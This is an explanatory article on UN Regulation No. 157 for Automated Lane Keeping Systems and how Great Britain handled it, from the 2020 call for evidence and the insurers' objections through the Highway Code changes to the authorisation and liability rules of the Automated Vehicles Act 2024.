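# UN Regulation No. 157 in the United Kingdom: the consultation on Automated Lane Keeping Systems and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

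## What the regulation allows, and what the government asked in August 2020

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international technical standard for Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS), which control a car's speed and its position within one motorway lane for long periods without input from the driver. ALKS was meant to take over the driving, whereas earlier driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, left the driver responsible for it at all times.

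The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 157 on 24 June 2020. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. It was a cautious first step, and the forum did not adopt global rules for fully autonomous driving systems until June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each country still had to decide the legal status of the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. Great Britain began that work in August 2020 with a call for evidence.

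### Approval under the 1958 Agreement

In much of the world, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. This is an official confirmation that the model, or a system in it, meets the technical requirements. Under the 1958 Agreement, a treaty among countries that use WP.29's regulations, one country's authority carries out the checks and declares that the type conforms to a given UN regulation (United Nations, 2016). Every other country applying that regulation must then accept the approval for its own market, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Because of this mutual recognition, British officials cannot ask for a second test of an ALKS that the German authority has approved.

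A new regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of being notified, and any country can decline at the outset to apply it. No. 157 was adopted by 42 votes to none, with one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks WP.29's documents. The United Nations treaty record dates the notice to 22 July 2020 and the entry into force to 22 January 2021, when the United Kingdom began applying the regulation.

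Under the treaty, a country accepts an approved car as conforming only to "the relevant part" of its national legislation. For a technical regulation, that part is the rules on how manufacturers build and equip cars. Countries may keep their other laws, including those on how people drive.

### One use of the system, step by step

The 2020 version of the regulation covered only passenger cars, at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. In Britain, in practice, this meant motorway traffic jams. The car had to stay in its lane, and its tyres could not cross the lane marking even in an emergency swerve.

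The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), a reprint with the first small amendments, sets the conditions that must be met before ALKS will start when a driver switches it on. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check and have no fault affecting its operation, and its data recorder must be working. The road must be of the right kind, and the weather and surroundings must be within the system's limits.

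Once engaged, the system keeps its distance from the car in front: at 60 km/h, at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. It must cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and for some situations the regulation defines preventable with a formula. When a slower car cuts in, ALKS must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars, in metres per second. That amounts to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of about a third of a second. If the ALKS car is doing 60 km/h and the other 24 km/h, the threshold is just under 1.2 seconds, a gap of about 12 metres. The rule also assumes that the other car holds a steady speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations without a specific rule, the yardstick is what a competent and careful human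 driver could do to minimise the risk.

The system also monitors the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system issues a transition demand, which is a request that the driver take back the driving. The system must also have at least two separate signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. The availability test is easy to meet, since even a driver absorbed in a film on the dashboard screen can still blink and move.

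The system also issues a transition demand when the car nears its motorway exit, when it meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or when any failure affects the system's operation. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film on the built-in screen stops. Within 4 seconds the warnings must grow stronger and, if the car is moving, include vibration. The system keeps driving in the meantime. The driver can take over by steering, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by holding the wheel and visibly paying attention.

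If none of this happens, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, or at once if the car or the system has failed severely. The hazard lights come on and the car slows to a halt in its lane. Stopping from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about four seconds and 35 metres. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), the paper that launched the call for evidence, gave 4 m/s² as the maximum deceleration except in an emergency. Under the regulation, the car must aim to stay within that limit but may brake harder for very short moments or after a severe failure.

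Under the regulation's time limits, a driver who falls asleep just after satisfying the availability check could go 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand, and at least another 10 before the car began to stop. At 60 km/h, the car would travel over 900 metres in that time. A stricter design could react sooner, but the regulation does not require one.

The stop is also in a live lane, which the British delegation had not wanted. At a February 2020 meeting of WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, the UK expert backed the car industry's argument for allowing lane changes during these manoeuvres, according to a report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The 2020 text did not include lane changes.

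Every ALKS car also carries a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs when and how the system went on or off, each transition demand and its reason, and any moment when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, minimum risk manoeuvres and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second, and a link to the software version in use. The required entries do not include speed, steering angle or pictures of the road. An investigator could use them to learn whether the driver or the system was driving at the moment of a crash, but would learn rather little about why it happened. National law determines who may read the data.

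### What the regulation left to national law

Paragraph 5.1.2 of the regulation requires an activated system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Those rules differ between countries, but an approval granted in one country can be used in others. The approval form in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) has a table of countries, including the United Kingdom, where the authority notes whether the manufacturer has declared an assessment against local rules. The Department for Transport listed the other evidence as an audit of safety documents and a demonstration drive in the country where the test takes place. So a car approved in the Netherlands could arrive in Britain after a demonstration drive on Dutch motorways, with only documents and the manufacturer's declaration to show that it complied with British rules.

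The regulation sets no duties for the driver. Its introduction leaves driver behaviour to each country, so it does not cover whether the driver may read email while ALKS is engaged or must pay the fine if the car speeds.

Britain already had a statute on automated vehicles, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (AEVA), but the government had not yet brought the relevant part into force. AEVA defines an automated vehicle as one that, in the opinion of the Secretary of State, can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances, and that people may lawfully use in that way on British roads. A vehicle is "driving itself" in a mode where it "is not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored" by any individual. The monitoring condition is the harder one to meet, because a car that steers itself well still fails it if someone has to watch for police cars.

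The Secretary of State records the models that qualify, a decision known as listing. The Department for Transport stressed that the minister has no discretion and decides only whether the facts about a model meet the definition. Listing mainly affects insurance. If a listed car causes a crash while driving itself, the victim claims from the car's insurer, as after any ordinary crash. The insurer pays first, and any dispute over whether the manufacturer was to blame can come later. Without listing, ALKS might be only another assistance feature, and the driver would still have to watch the road.

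### The call for evidence

The Department for Transport ran a call for evidence from 18 August to 27 October 2020. The official record, *Safe use of Automated Lane Keeping System on GB motorways* (Department for Transport, 2021), classes it that way, although people often call it a consultation and the paper itself uses that word in places. At this stage the government was collecting information and testing ideas, and it planned a public consultation on the detailed changes afterwards. The formal consultation came in 2021 and concerned the Highway Code, the official collection of Britain's road rules.

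The paper suggested that the Secretary of State's list could refer to Regulation No. 157, so that any car approved under it would automatically become an automated vehicle under AEVA. With mutual recognition, a foreign approval authority would then in effect have decided whether a driver in Britain counted as driving. The Department asked whether anyone had concerns about this.

To judge whether ALKS met AEVA's definition, officials had written two tests, with input from the Law Commissions' team then reviewing the law on automated vehicles. The control test is easy to pass. An individual is not controlling the vehicle if that person controls neither its longitudinal movement (speed, acceleration, braking and gear selection) nor its steering. The monitoring test asks for more. Nobody needs to monitor the vehicle if, without human monitoring, it can safely do all of the following:

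1. obey the relevant road traffic rules;
2. avoid collisions that "a competent and careful driver could avoid";
3. show reasonable consideration to other road users;
4. keep out of positions in which it would be the cause of a collision;
5. recognise when it is outside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions in which its designers intended it to drive.

The Department for Transport's preliminary assessment matched each criterion to paragraphs of the regulation. It matched the first to paragraph 5.1.2, which requires the car to obey local traffic rules. This is close to circular, because it treats the requirement to obey the rules as evidence that the car will obey them. By January 2021, in the Department's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), officials had narrowed this criterion to rules that relate to the driving task itself.

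The paper examined particular situations more closely. In one, a police officer notices that an ALKS car has a faulty brake light, pulls in behind it and switches on the blue lights. The Highway Code requires the driver to pull over and stop. ALKS cannot pull over, but it could issue a transition demand, provided it detected the police car. The regulation gives an approaching emergency vehicle as an example of an event that calls for a transition demand, but it does not explicitly require rear-facing sensors. The Department also wondered whether a 10-second handover was quick enough, even if the system detected the police car.

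In another, a motorcyclist filtering between lanes has a minor collision with an ALKS car and falls into the road. A driver in such a collision must stop and give their details. The regulation requires the car to halt after a "detectable collision", but sets no standard for detecting one. The car might not detect a light knock and would then carry on, with the driver unaware that anyone was hurt.

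The last case involves a temporary 30 mph limit, shown in a red ring on a gantry above the lane. Testers must verify that the car's sensors reach at least 46 metres ahead and cover the full width of the lanes on either side, but they do not have to check its view upwards. While ALKS was limited to 37 mph, a car that missed the sign would exceed the temporary limit by at most 7 mph. However, speeding is a strict liability offence, and the Department conceded that a driver with no duty to watch the road might have no clear defence. It offered no solution but said it would work on one with the enforcement authorities.

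The minimum risk manoeuvre posed a legal problem because stopping on a motorway carriageway is an offence except in listed cases such as breakdown or emergency. Stopping could also get the car hit from behind, which counts against ALKS on the fourth monitoring criterion. The Department proposed to exempt drivers when ALKS made an unjustified stop without warning. A driver who was able to respond to a transition demand but ignored it would still face prosecution, as an incentive to take the wheel. The Department also proposed to amend the Highway Code so that drivers could rely on ALKS but had to stay alert to a transition demand, and asked whether to relax the ban on screens showing films within the driver's view. It acknowledged that no one could determine whether ALKS met AEVA's definition until such changes had been made.

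### The 70 mph proposal

In the consultation paper, the government said it was considering letting ALKS run at up to 70 mph, the national motorway limit and nearly twice the regulation's maximum. The manufacturer would have to declare that its system could run safely at that speed while still meeting the regulation's other technical requirements, those "not affected by this higher maximum speed". The Department for Transport described no separate British test of that declaration. It understood that some manufacturers might already be able to meet the condition.

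Brexit provided the legal basis, because once the transition period ended, the United Kingdom would act independently at UNECE and have what the paper called "new flexibilities" over what it required of new vehicles in Great Britain. It could add requirements for faster systems, as long as they did not conflict with the regulation's existing ones. But the 60 km/h limit was one of those existing requirements, and the paper did not explain how allowing 70 mph would be compatible with it.

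The technical condition was also harder to apply than it looked, because several of the regulation's figures make sense only at low speed. To stop within the minimum detection range of 46 metres, a car travelling at 60 km/h has to brake moderately, at about 3 m/s². At 70 mph it would have to brake at about 10.6 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. The regulation separately required the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any operating speed. Manufacturers would therefore have had to fit longer-range sensors, but the regulation did not specify the range. Its table of following distances also ended at 60 km/h. The higher speed would become one of insurers' main objections.

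Germany also wanted a higher speed limit, and proposed 130 km/h (81 mph) at a UN working party meeting in September 2020, while the call for evidence was still open. The meeting report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), lists the UK expert among those "rather supportive". GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* summarises the resulting amendment, which also added lane changes and provisions on responding to emergency vehicles. The amendment came into force on 4 January 2023.

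## Insurers' objections and the government's decisions, 2020 to 2022

In October 2020, while the call for evidence was still open, two insurance industry bodies opposed the government's plan in Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020). Thatcham Research is a British vehicle safety centre that helps insurers rate cars by risk, and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) is the insurers' trade body. Both wanted the government either to class ALKS as assisted driving, so that the driver had to keep watching the road, or to wait until the technology was better. Insurers had a direct stake because they would be the first to pay when a car listed as automated crashed while driving itself.

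### The case for calling ALKS assisted driving

The two bodies had published 12 principles for safe automated driving in 2019. Thatcham Research's *‘Guardian Angel’ role for Automated Driving systems vital to safe implementation* lists some of them. The car must teach its driver how the automated functions work, confine those functions to motorways, and show at all times who is responsible for driving. If the driver fails to take over, the car must choose the safest manoeuvre for the conditions. Matthew Avery, Thatcham's director of research, added that this "should never mean simply deactivating automation or stopping in a live lane". Thatcham also thought that if a system met all 12 principles, drivers might text, email or watch a film on the motorway, as long as they used the car's own screen.

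By Thatcham Research's count, ALKS met only 2 of the 12. The October press release does not identify the two, but it describes three situations in which Thatcham expected ALKS to do worse than an attentive driver:

- Debris lies in the lane. Debris caused 11 serious accidents on UK motorways in 2019. ALKS might not detect it and would carry on at its set speed, whereas a driver could change lanes.
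- A pedestrian steps onto the carriageway from a broken-down car. Pedestrians made up 23% of the people killed or seriously injured on motorways in 2019. A driver would slow down or move over, but ALKS has to stay in its lane and would continue towards the pedestrian "at motorway speed".
- A red X on a sign closes the lane. Cars driving in closed lanes caused 70 accidents in 2019 on smart motorways, which use electronic signs to manage traffic. ALKS might miss the sign, or it might recognise the closure and stop under the X, creating another hazard.

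The figures show that these hazards are real, but human drivers were responsible for the cars in all of those accidents, so the figures don't show how ALKS would compare. The 70 accidents in closed lanes suggest that human drivers also miss or ignore the red X.

Thatcham's main technical argument was about time. The sensors in existing assisted-driving cars could see about 120 metres ahead, which at motorway speed left a driver 4 seconds to take over. Studies suggested that a driver needed more than 15 seconds to re-engage and react properly. Thatcham put the gap at 500 metres. The same sums can be done for both of the speeds under discussion:

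| | 37 mph (60 km/h) | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Time to cover 120 m | 7.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Distance covered in 15 s | 250 m | 470 m |
| Shortfall beyond the 120 m sensor range | 130 m | 350 m |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 122 m |

The 4-second figure is about right, but Thatcham's figure of 500 metres for the shortfall is too high. At 70 mph, a car covers about 470 metres in a 15-second reaction time, and its sensors have a range of 120 metres, so the shortfall is about 350 metres. A shortfall of 500 metres would imply a reaction time of nearly 20 seconds. Thatcham may have given the approximate total distance instead of the shortfall.

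Even at 37 mph, a driver who needs 15 seconds would react too late, but the regulation relies on the system to brake for obstacles. Paragraph 5.2.4, which the Department for Transport quoted in its January 2021 assessment, requires the system to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. Paragraph 5.2.5 requires it to respond to obstacles that appear suddenly. The relevant distance is therefore the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration.

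From 37 mph, a moderate stop takes 35 metres, well within the sensors' range. From 70 mph it takes 122 metres, slightly beyond their range. Braking harder, at 5 m/s², would cut that to 98 metres, but would leave only 0.7 seconds for the system to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes. Thatcham's argument was therefore good against the 70 mph proposal but much weaker against ALKS at its approved speed.

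Some of the objections still hold at 37 mph. A system can only brake for what it detects, and a loose tyre or exhaust pipe is harder to detect than a car. The Department's list of track tests includes a stationary road user blocking the lane and an obstacle that appears when the car in front moves aside, but not small debris. The pedestrian example is less convincing, since the car would be travelling at half motorway speed and would have to brake. Still, an attentive driver might slow down on seeing the broken-down car, before anyone stepped out.

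The red X is the hardest of the three cases to answer. Testers did not have to check the car's upward view, so the car might well miss a sign above the lane. If it did recognise the closure, it could issue a transition demand, a step that Thatcham left out. But at 37 mph it could travel about 170 metres along the closed lane in the 10 seconds before it began to stop. It could not change lanes or reach the hard shoulder at any speed.

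Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also raised problems that a lower speed would not solve. Joseph Smyth of WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, worked with the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors on a response to the government. In the University of Warwick's *ALKS cannot be on roads by Spring* (2020), Smyth said there was no consensus on which kind of driver monitoring worked in real conditions. Eye tracking, for example, would not work if the driver wore sunglasses. The researchers wanted the government to set minimum standards for driver monitoring and for the design of the car's controls and displays, and they warned that training should not make up for poor design. They also asked whether people who got used to doing other things while the car drove would do them more often when driving themselves, an effect that no approval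 test of the car could detect.

These concerns relate to the regulation's reliance on the driver. ALKS must brake for an obstacle by itself, but the driver must respond when the system reaches its limits, and the system accepts actions as slight as blinking as signs that the driver is available.

### The 186 responses

The Department for Transport received 186 responses to the call for evidence, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations. It reported these results, in percentages of all respondents:

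| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any concerns about automatically treating every approved ALKS car as automated? | 41 | 33 | 10 | 16 |
| Agree with the preliminary assessment of ALKS? | 31 | 28 | 17 | 24 |
| Is 10 seconds fast enough to comply with the rules on responding to enforcement vehicles? | 26 | 44 | 11 | 19 |
| Exempt drivers from prosecution for unjustified stops? | 41 | 35 | 4 | 20 |
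| Let drivers do other things while ALKS is on? | 32 | 45 | 6 | 17 |
| Agree with the approach to 70 mph? | 37 | 41 | 7 | 15 |

The Department wrote that "a small majority" opposed the 70 mph proposal. About 53% of those who answered yes or no were against it, but opponents were a minority of all respondents and outnumbered supporters by fewer than ten people. The Department also used "majority" for the 41% who had concerns about automatic listing and the 45% who opposed letting drivers do other things.

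Because respondents chose to take part, the positions of the different groups are more informative than the percentages, which are a poor guide to public opinion. Nine of the 12 insurance companies opposed the 70 mph approach, two did not know, and one raised concerns without taking a position. Vehicle manufacturers wanted higher speeds, but preferred to get them by amending the UN regulation. An amendment would have suited companies selling in many countries, because other countries would not have had to recognise approvals under a purely British standard. Even a few supporters of the proposal wanted more assurance than a manufacturer's declaration.

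### The decisions of April 2021

The government announced its decisions on 28 April 2021. According to the Department for Transport's *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* (2021), cars with ALKS could legally count as self-driving at up to 37 mph on motorways, and the first might be on British roads by the end of 2021.

The government rejected the insurers' classification and expected to list ALKS cars as automated vehicles, but it dropped the idea of listing them all by default. The Secretary of State would instead decide on each model after it had received whole-vehicle type approval, which covers the whole car rather than one system. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), Britain's type approval authority, would first check that the model's ALKS approval was valid for British roads and then notify the Department for Transport. The Secretary of State would list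 the model unless officials at either body knew of evidence that it could not drive itself safely and lawfully.

Britain would therefore accept another country's technical approval but decide the car's legal status itself. In practice, that decision was mostly a check of documents, with a strong presumption in favour of listing the car. The VCA planned to test ALKS on British roads, but only as the cars became available.

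The insurers had argued that a system which relies on a driver to take back control is an assistance system. The Department disagreed, citing the Law Commissions' view that a car can be driving itself even if a person has to take over after a timely warning. A car that handed back control without warning would not count as driving itself. AEVA's definition supports the Department, because it depends on whether anyone needs to monitor the car, and a person waiting for an alarm is not monitoring it. However, this holds only if the alarm reliably sounds when it should.

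The evidence for that was thin. The Department had earlier doubted whether ALKS could respond to a police car, stop after a minor collision and read British signs. It now concluded, based on the consultation responses and conversations with stakeholders, that ALKS cars were required to do all three and could do so. It cited no test results, and many respondents had thought that ALKS would not detect a police car behind the car.

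The government made no domestic rule for 70 mph, but planned to commission research into the technical requirements for driving faster and changing lanes. It would use the findings for British approval rules and in negotiations at UNECE.

The Department also abandoned the planned exemption for drivers whose cars made an unjustified stop on a motorway, even though more respondents had supported it than opposed it. It found that it could not legally exempt the driver without also exempting a car that was driving itself, and it wanted automated cars to remain subject to the ban on stopping in a lane. It conceded that prosecuting a driver for a stop the system had made "would seem unfair". But moving responsibility away from the driver would take an Act of Parliament.

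The car industry welcomed the announcement. Mike Hawes, head of its trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, estimated that automated driving could save 3,900 lives and avert 47,000 serious accidents within ten years. That estimate was for automated driving in general, and a system that worked only in slow motorway traffic could have provided only a small part of that benefit.

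Thatcham and the ABI replied the same day. Thatcham Research's *Government urged to take caution in paving the way for automated driving* (2021) lists four "non-negotiable" conditions for classing ALKS as automated:

1. The car can change lanes safely to avoid an incident, and the law allows it to.
2. It can find a safe place at the side of the road and does not stop in a live lane.
3. It can recognise UK road signs, and an independent organisation confirms this.
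4. After any incident, data showing whether the driver or the car was in charge is available remotely through a neutral server.

The 2020 regulation required ALKS to stay in its lane, so no car that complied with it could meet the conditions on lane changes and safe stopping places. The insurers were in effect asking the government to wait for a new version. Britain had more control over the other two conditions. It could ask for proof that a car read British signs and make rules on access to crash data, although in April 2021 the Department for Transport promised only to help insurers and manufacturers reach an agreement on data.

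### The Highway Code

The government also had to tell drivers what they could do in a car that was driving itself. Its consultation on a new section of the Highway Code ran until 28 May 2021 and drew 59 responses, according to the Department for Transport's *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles* (2022). Most respondents broadly supported the new section but wanted more detail about what drivers could and could not do. Some objected to the words "you do not have to pay attention".

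The revised text of April 2022 dropped that sentence. It also replaced "automated" with "self-driving", which members of the public had understood better in research for the Department. In *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles*, a commentary for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Allchorne and McCabe (2022) pointed out that people could confuse "automated" with an automatic gearbox. They welcomed the removal of the sentence about attention but still thought the government should class ALKS as driver assistance.

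The removal made little substantive difference. Under the new text, drivers still do not need to monitor a self-driving car or pay attention to the road. They must stay awake, in the driving seat and fit to drive, and be ready to take over when the car prompts them. The government also decided to let them view any content on the car's built-in screen, which cuts out when the car issues a transition demand. Using a handheld phone remained illegal. The Department for Transport had reviewed research suggesting that using handheld devices markedly affects how long drivers take to respond, and a phone might keep playing a film after a transition demand. These permissions apply only in cars that the Secretary of State has listed.

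The new section also states that, as a driver, "you are not responsible for how it drives". The amendment did not change offences such as speeding, and the Department was still talking to the police and the Crown Prosecution Service about how to prevent unfair prosecutions. The Department described the amendment as an interim measure until Parliament could legislate.

### Higher speeds and an empty list

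In June 2022, UNECE's WP.29 adopted the amendment that followed Germany's proposal. It raised the maximum speed on motorways to 130 km/h (81 mph) and let each country decide whether to apply the change, according to the UNECE announcement reprinted by the robotics news site Rocking Robots. Manufacturers had preferred this route. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the system as primarily a traffic jam assistant, but the amendment extended the standard to cover Britain's full motorway speed.

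The amendment only partly met the insurers' objections. It permits automated lane changes, an ability that Thatcham and the ABI had called essential. But higher speeds also require sensors with a longer range. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 163 metres to stop, and Thatcham had given the range of existing systems as 120 metres.

British officials have also become more specific about what they require before listing a car. The Vehicle Certification Agency still expects a car approved under the regulation for use in the United Kingdom to qualify, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, but it reviews each case. Manufacturers must provide adequate evidence that the car can comply with British traffic rules and that they have sufficiently validated the system in Great Britain. They must also explain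 how to download the data from the car's recorder and how long the recorder keeps it. A manufacturer that wants to add ALKS to cars already on the road through a software update must explain how it will get owners' consent and inform them of their duty to tell their insurer.

These requirements partly meet the insurers' conditions on road signs and data, although the agency reviews the manufacturer's evidence and does not commission an independent test. The review does not change Britain's duty to recognise foreign approvals, so a car can have a valid ALKS approval without counting as self-driving in British law.

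As of May 2026, no car had passed this last step. The Department for Transport's official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was empty when the government first published it on 20 April 2022 and still empty four years later. The page showed no updates in between, so a model is very unlikely to have been added and then removed. The list does not record applications, so it does not show whether manufacturers applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

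## The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and international approvals, to December 2026

The Highway Code changes of April 2022 were an interim measure until Parliament legislated on 20 May 2024. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces AEVA's list with authorisation, a decision by the Secretary of State that a vehicle is legally self-driving. The Law Commissions had recommended in January 2022 that Britain make this decision separately from type approval. The Act is a framework, and ministers still have to write most of the detailed rules.

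### The self-driving test

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature meant to let it travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". As under AEVA, a car that relies on transition demands can therefore pass.

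Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it runs an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Section 44 defines an infraction as anything the vehicle does with the feature engaged that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. In 2020, officials treated the UN regulation's requirement to obey local rules as evidence that a car would obey them, but the minister must now judge how likely the car is to break them.

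A feature can pass the test on some roads or in some weather conditions but not in others. Section 4 therefore requires each authorisation to specify where and when the feature passes, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving while the feature is engaged. An authorisation for ALKS might, for example, cover motorways up to a stated speed.

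The 2024 Act also gives the minister discretion. The Department for Transport had read AEVA as obliging the minister to list any model that met the definition, whereas under section 3 of the new Act the minister "may" authorise a vehicle that passes the test and meets the other requirements.

### How safe is safe enough

Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. Parliament went further than the Law Commissions, which had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft Statement, opinion was divided, and the Commissions recommended only that the law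 require the minister to publish a standard.

The Act requires the principles to aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first Statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect.

In its draft of June 2026, the Department for Transport chose the minimum standard, safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. It argued that this is already safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher British standard would add to what manufacturers must show internationally and delay the cars' arrival. Some respondents to an earlier call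 for evidence had thought the minimum unambitious for machines that do not get tired. The consultancy DG Cities had also found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

The Department cited data from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. However, this comparison is with the general driving population, so it does not show how the cars would compare with careful and competent drivers. The data also come from one company's taxi service, which is very different from driving a private car on a British motorway. If anything, the figures suggest that at least one company could meet a more demanding standard, so the lack of a definition is the better argument for the minimum.

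The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures would be available only after the minister had decided on authorisation. The ten draft principles instead mostly describe how a car should behave. For example, it should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather, and interact safely with the emergency services. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

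The tenth principle is directly relevant to foreign approvals. Cars should take account of the territory where they will operate. Any comparison with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of unimpaired, law-abiding drivers in Great Britain, so a manufacturer could not rely on figures from German motorways alone.

The draft does not cover the handover back to the user-in-charge, which was the subject of much of the dispute over ALKS. The Department intends to cover it elsewhere in the framework. Section 7 of the Act requires ministers to set rules ensuring that anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive a transition demand and has enough time to take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and deal safely with a demand that goes unanswered.

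### Who answers for the driving

Under section 47, a user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged. For example, if the car misses a temporary 30 mph sign, the person in the driving seat is not guilty of speeding. If the car hands back control when a collision is already unavoidable, the person is still protected as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

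For other purposes, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, and so must hold a licence and be sober. Section 48 also makes exceptions to the immunity:

- The transition period has ended, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the unanswered demand.
- The offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and the user-in-charge has chosen to leave it there.
- The car has used a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
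- The user-in-charge has deliberately tampered with the car so that the feature runs outside its authorised limits, or knows that someone else has.

A user-in-charge who ignores a transition demand loses the immunity and could be prosecuted if the ALKS car then stops in a motorway lane, unless the car handled the stop unsafely. If the car stops without warning and for no good reason, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity. This resolves a problem that the Department had left to Parliament in 2021.

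Under section 51, anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had run out. The log that Regulation No. 157 requires would be the obvious evidence.

Section 57 of the Act also lets a police officer direct an ALKS vehicle to stop by any signal that its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive. If the authorisation rules allow it, a car with a user-in-charge does not commit an infraction when it immediately issues a transition demand and passes the instruction to the user-in-charge before the transition period ends.

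Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or individual that takes over responsibility for the driving itself and must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test, which in practice means maintaining its software for years after the sale.

A single traffic infraction is enough for the minister to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, fine the entity, order it to prevent a repetition, or make it compensate road users for loss or "annoyance". Regulations must set the maximum fine and may link it to turnover.

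These are civil and regulatory sanctions, and the entity does not get a driving conviction. However, giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding required information, is a crime that carries up to 5 years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the original offence are also guilty of it.

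### What a Regulation No. 157 approval now proves

The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle type approval and authorisation as separate processes, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A Regulation No. 157 approval from another country, which certifies that the system met the UN requirements on matters such as braking, driver monitoring and data recording, still counts towards type approval in Britain.

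Part 1 of the Act gives such an approval no automatic weight in authorisation. The minister must still decide whether the car is likely enough to obey British traffic rules, on which roads it can do so, and whether a suitable company will take responsibility for it. If the minister refuses authorisation, the approval remains valid and a manufacturer can still sell the car once the whole vehicle has type approval. The person at the wheel is then an ordinary driver and has to watch the road.

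Countries may use the same wording but define it differently. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an ALKS assessment that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. British officials have drawn up a list of competencies for automated vehicles, based on the framework that driving examiners use in Britain. The two standards may be similar, but a Dutch approval would rest on the Dutch definition.

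Section 91 lets ministers add, change or remove requirements in Britain's type approval legislation, most of which derives from EU law, to suit self-driving vehicles. They can also impose requirements on companies that type approval has not previously covered, such as authorised self-driving entities. But the power applies only to domestic law and does not release the United Kingdom from its treaty duty to accept UN approvals. Britain has more freedom in authorisation, which concerns legal responsibility rather than permission to sell.

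In the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* of June 2025, the government said it wanted the requirements of approval and authorisation to "mirror" each other as far as possible, to reduce the burden on companies. In December 2025 it asked what evidence from type approval, if any, should support an authorisation decision, and in June 2026 it said it would consult on the details of authorisation later. It has therefore signalled that it may accept UN evidence, but has not yet proposed how much. The more it accepts, the more authorisation will resemble the document check planned in 2021 for listing, although the minister must still form an opinion on whether a vehicle meets the self-driving test.

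The authorisation scheme covers only Great Britain. Northern Ireland requires EU type approvals under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement. The government's stated presumption is to align the British type approval scheme with EU rules.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

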